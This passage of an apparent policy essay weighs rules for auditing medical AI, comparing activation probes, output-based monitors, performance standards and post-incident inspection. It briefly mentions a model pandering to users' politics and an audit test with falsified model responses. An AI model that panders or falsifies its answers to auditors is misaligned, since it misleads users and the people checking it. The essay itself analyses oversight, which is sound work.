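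One example is proving that a problem is absent. Black-box tests can find cases where a model panders to a user's politics, but they can't show that there are no others. If no classifier could predict the user's politics from the model's internals, that would be stronger evidence. However, such evidence will rarely be available, because activations preserve nearly everything in the input. A probe could probably detect a patient's insurance status in a triage model even if the model ignored it.

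Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They point out that the same training data or design can produce models that behave very differently, so an auditor has to test the trained model itself. Black-box access exposes few secrets, allows tests of situations that haven't happened yet, and, unlike a probe, still works after the vendor redesigns the model. Cen and Alur also say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor and the hospital get the same model.

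The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues want deeper access when more scrutiny is needed, and Cen and Alur accept that outputs alone may not explain an individual mistake. Cen and Alur mainly contribute a way to decide when the evidence is sufficient. They treat an audit as a statistical test, so the regulator must choose what to presume and who has to prove otherwise.

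Suppose the law allows hallucinations in at most 1.5% of summary sentences, and an auditor checks 1,000 sentences. A model exactly at the limit would produce 15 errors on average. If the law presumes that the product complies, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting that presumption, the auditor has to find at least 23 errors to fail it. If the law presumes that the product doesn't comply, and accepts the same risk, the device maker has to show 8 errors or fewer to pass. Both figures assume that errors are independent. A product with 9 to 22 errors would therefore pass under the first presumption and fail under the second.

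The presumption also affects how much companies disclose. A company gains by revealing little if the auditor has to prove a violation, but if the company has to prove compliance, it has a reason to offer any evidence that helps, possibly including results from activations. Regulators could therefore get some of the benefits of an access rule by requiring companies to prove compliance. This would work less well for a device maker that rents its model, because the maker can offer only what the vendor gives it.

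Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, propose that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose of an audit. A vendor that refused to provide activations might, for example, pay clinicians to label more errors instead. The proposal is sensible, but the value of access varied so much between models in their tests that a law shouldn't fix how much data or computing power can replace it. Their method also requires a researcher who already has every level of access, so someone needs deep access to a few commercial models before regulators can know whether hospitals need any.

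### Understanding a model and authorising its use

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) distinguish two claims that people often confuse. The "open-box principle" is that evidence about a model's internals is relevant to deciding whether to use it. The "open-box fallacy" is that this evidence should settle the decision. They argue that regulators should authorise a specific use, since the same model could be acceptable for drafting letters but unacceptable for diagnosing patients on its own.

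They would require six things of each use: a defined scope, a way to check outputs, monitoring, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and conditions for withdrawing the system. Each scores 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

score = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

Even with an excellent probe, a summariser would score 0 if nobody had decided when to switch it off. Access to activations could strengthen the checks or the monitoring, but it could not make up for a missing appeal process.

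Konrad and colleagues compare regulating AI models to licensing surgeons. Medicine relies on exams, supervision, outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a licence, and it doesn't need a theory of the surgeon's brain. The comparison shows that people can reasonably use expertise they can't inspect, but not that they should decline to look when looking takes little effort, as it does with activations. A flaw in a popular model can also affect thousands of hospitals at once, whereas a surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients.

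The 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues reported has been cited to show that understanding a model doesn't bring control over it. That figure is unreliable, but other experiments have also failed to correct models by changing their internals.

Basu and colleagues conclude more narrowly that regulators should require evidence that an interpretability tool helps both to detect and to correct errors. This is a good test if it counts corrections made by people. If the tool had to correct the model without human help, almost every current probe would fail, including some that might help a doctor. Regulators should apply the same test to monitors that use only text.

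### The case against a mandate

The Consumer Technology Association (2025), whose members include developers of large language models, asked the FDA to keep third-party model developers outside its quality system rules for device makers. It also asked the agency to focus on performance instead of transparency about training data, and to protect proprietary information. Its letter doesn't mention activations, but the same reasoning applies to them. A vendor builds one model for thousands of uses and can't know how a particular hospital will use it, but the device maker knows this and can measure how often its product fails. If those measurements show that the product is safe, access to the model's internals adds cost and risk for little benefit, and a law that requires it may lock in a method that researchers later abandon.

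This argument is strong where tests can find the errors that matter, but weaker where a vendor changes its model without notice or a model repeats the same mistake in every sample. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. "Always" is too strong if the claim is extended to internal access in general. In Goyal and colleagues' test with falsified responses, an auditor who received only the model's yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess.

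Industry groups have also objected to inspection by public authorities. When the European Commission consulted on its draft rules for inspecting general-purpose models, BSA (2026), which represents business software companies, raised concerns about the scope of the access powers. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) called for "significant improvements", while the Future of Life Institute (2026) supported broad access. Bitkom (2025), a German technology association, listed both access to source code and the plan for monitoring products after sale among the AI Act's "unnecessary provisions". Removing both is hard to defend, because the best argument against access is that companies can monitor performance instead.

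Hospitals want something different from either side. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association complained that the "black box" nature of many AI systems makes flaws harder for hospitals to identify. But it asked for performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and regular information from vendors, not activations. It also warned that rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI tools. Such a hospital would have no use for raw activations, though a reliable warning might help it.

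### Five possible rules

| Rule | Who must comply | Evidence that would justify it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation hook for every medical use | Every vendor whose model is in medical use | Activations add a lot to good output-based monitors across most products | Vendors expose an uninformative layer |
| Hook above a risk threshold | Vendors of models in high-risk products | The same benefit, but only in those products | Device makers present products as low-risk |
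| Performance standard that any method may meet | Device makers | Test results that predict errors in real use | Device makers tune products to the test |
| Inspection on request after an incident | Vendors, device makers and hospitals | Incidents that logs and repeat tests can't explain | Nobody reports the incident, or the vendor has deleted the model |
| No new duty beyond testing and monitoring outputs | Device makers, where existing rules apply | Output-based monitors do as well as probes in real products | Monitoring exists mostly on paper |

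Requiring a universal hook is the easiest rule to state but the hardest to justify. It would cover a tool that drafts appointment letters as well as one that looks for strokes. A vendor could comply by exposing a layer that is useless for detecting errors, so the law would need to specify how informative the activations must be. Regulators would also have to update the law as companies change how they build models. If a future product passed each request among several models, for instance, the regulator would have to decide which of them needed a hook.

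A risk threshold avoids most of the pointless cases, but someone has to define risk. The Consumer Technology Association suggests borrowing two measures from the FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug development. "Model influence" is roughly how much a decision depends on the model, and "decision consequence" is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The penicillin summary had high influence because the doctor read nothing else. The model's maker could argue that the influence was low because the doctor was free to open the records. A regulator could settle this by measuring how often doctors open them.

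Complexity would be a worse threshold, because a simple model that decides who gets an ambulance is more dangerous than a complex one that writes appointment letters. According to RAPS, the device industry groups AdvaMed and MDMA objected that many recommendations in the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices are less relevant to simple models, and MDMA wanted the guidance narrowed to complex AI. Such a limit may be reasonable for paperwork.

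A performance standard leaves the method to the device maker, so it should stay useful for longer. It still needs the right target. An obvious choice would be to require monitors to catch 80% of errors, but what matters to patients is how many errors get through:

undetected errors = errors made × (1 − sensitivity)

Regulators should limit undetected serious errors and false alarms, and test for both again after each model update. A rule that monitors must catch 80% of errors could reject the safer product. Suppose one model makes 150 errors in 10,000 sentences and its monitor catches 80% of them, so 30 go undetected. A better model makes 40 errors and its monitor catches only half, so 20 go undetected, but only the first product would pass. To estimate how many errors a monitor misses, clinicians could check a sample of unflagged sentences. If they found no errors in 1,000, they could be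 95% confident that the true error rate among unflagged sentences was below about 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000.

The test records should include errors that the model makes consistently. Otherwise a device maker could pass the test with a monitor that misses the mother's allergy every time.

Rules for inspection after an incident need to set detailed terms in advance. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, which Goyal and colleagues describe as the only external investigation, shows how limited an inspection can be without them. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. A medical rule should guarantee that inspectors can run the exact version of the model involved in the incident on the exact input it received. Casper and colleagues suggest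 a process for vendors to contest particular requests, which would be better than letting them refuse.

The rule also needs a sensible trigger for inspections. California's SB 53 did not require the Hugging Face attack to be reported, because the law defines critical incidents narrowly. The American Hospital Association complains of a similar gap in the FDA's system for reporting device problems, which has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for problems specific to AI. A cluster of invented allergies should trigger an inspection even if no patient has been hurt.

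Regulators could reasonably add no new duty if existing monitoring worked well. But Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that the documents for only 62 of 692 AI devices authorised by the FDA (9%) included a prospective study of performance after sale. Some of the other makers may monitor their products without mentioning it in those documents. Still, a regulator who rejects access in the belief that output monitoring is enough should first make sure that companies are doing it.

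### Would vendors stop serving hospitals?

There is little public evidence on whether requiring a hook would drive vendors out of medicine. The Consumer Technology Association warns of unnecessary burdens but doesn't claim that any company would withdraw. A vendor's decision would depend largely on how the fixed cost of a hook compares with what it earns from medicine. If a hook cost $5 million a year to support, a vendor making $50 million a year from medical customers would probably stay, while one making $3 million would probably leave. A universal hook could therefore leave hospitals with a few large vendors. Hospitals would probably also pay part of the cost, since the American Hospital Association notes that device makers have often raised prices to cover the FDA's application fees.

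Losing a vendor could cancel out the benefit of better monitoring. Suppose a hospital's current model makes 150 errors in 10,000 sentences and an output-based monitor catches 70% of them, so 45 get through. The vendor leaves, and the hospital switches to a model with a probe that catches 80%. The hospital is better off only if the new model makes fewer than 225 errors, because 20% of 225 is 45. If the probe catches only 75%, the limit drops to 180. Probes have outperformed output-based monitors only slightly when both had the same labels, so hospitals would lose the benefit of access if the new model were much less accurate.

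A risk threshold would affect fewer vendors, but it would put pressure on the products where a good model matters most. A performance standard would put most of the burden on device makers, and a vendor could sell them activations or monitoring scores to help them pass. The standard could also drive out small device makers that can't afford the tests. Inspection after incidents would cost vendors less than a permanent hook, though they would have to keep old versions of their models and might worry about what an inspector would find. Adding no new duty would not drive anyone away.

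Either kind of hook would make open-weight models more attractive, because whoever runs one can already read its activations. But the company that published the weights often doesn't know who uses them and can't install a hook on someone else's computers. If the law made that company responsible, it might forbid medical use in its licence. Konrad and colleagues would instead give the duties to whoever builds the model into a product or service, which is the only workable answer. That builder could also save the model for later inspection. A performance standard would treat open and closed models alike, and adding no new duty wouldn't affect the choice between them.

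### Three products under the five rules

The rules differ most in how they would affect a product built on a rented model. Three products illustrate the difference. The maker of a device that checks X-rays for collapsed lungs owns its model. The summariser that falsely reported the penicillin allergy uses a model through a vendor's interface. A small company runs an open-weight model in its tool for sorting patients' messages by urgency.

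| Rule | X-ray device | Record summariser | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal hook | The maker adds a hook to its own model | The vendor must provide access or stop supplying the maker | The company already has the activations but must set up the hook |
| Hook above a risk threshold | Probably the same | Depends on how often doctors check the records | The same as a universal hook, since a missed emergency is high-risk |
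| Performance standard | The maker compares results with radiologists' findings | The maker compares summaries with records, and may need the vendor's help | The company has to check messages that the tool marked as harmless |
| Inspection after an incident | The maker can rerun the case itself | The vendor must have kept the model version | The company can rerun the case if it saved the message and the model |
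| No new duty | Existing device rules apply | In the US, there may be no device duties at all | Depends on whether the tool counts as a device |

For the X-ray device, an access rule would not force one company to reveal secrets to another. The maker can already use activations if they help, and if radiologists read the same images, it can steadily collect labelled errors. A performance standard and well-enforced existing rules would lead to much the same result. A hook would help only if regulators distrusted the maker's monitoring, and even then they could inspect the model without installing a permanent hook in every hospital.

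The choice of rule matters most for the summariser, and it depends on whether activations reveal errors that a comparison with the patient's records would miss. Suppose a text-based checker caught 120 of 150 errors. There would be a good case for a hook if a probe on the vendor's model caught 20 of the remaining 30 with few extra false alarms, but not if it caught only two. No one has published this test for the leading commercial models, so a performance standard is the better choice for now. The regulator would also have to bring the summariser under the standard. The American Hospital Association wants clinical decision support to be exempt, on the assumption that clinicians review the recommendations independently. If doctors rarely open the records, that assumption is wrong and can't justify exempting a summariser.

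A right of access would change nothing for the triage tool, because the company already has the whole model. It lacks labelled errors and possibly staff. Only 12 of the 200 real patient messages in Basu and colleagues' study contained a hazard. At that rate, clinicians would have to read nearly 1,700 messages to find 100 hazards. Those would have to include messages the tool had marked as harmless, since an emergency it missed might otherwise sit unread. A performance standard would force the company to do this review. If regulators required only a hook, the company could skip the review, and an inspector would learn only about the emergencies that somebody eventually noticed.

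A performance standard would therefore be useful for all three products, while a hook would give a device maker new information only about the summariser. Inspection after incidents would be worth adding, mainly because the summariser's vendor would otherwise have no reason to keep old versions of its model. To decide whether to go further, regulators could ask a few vendors to run probes on a shared set of medical summaries and compare the results with those of the best text-based checkers. This trial would require far less of vendors than a permanent hook, and it would test whether probes add to what text-based checkers find, as the case for a hook assumes.
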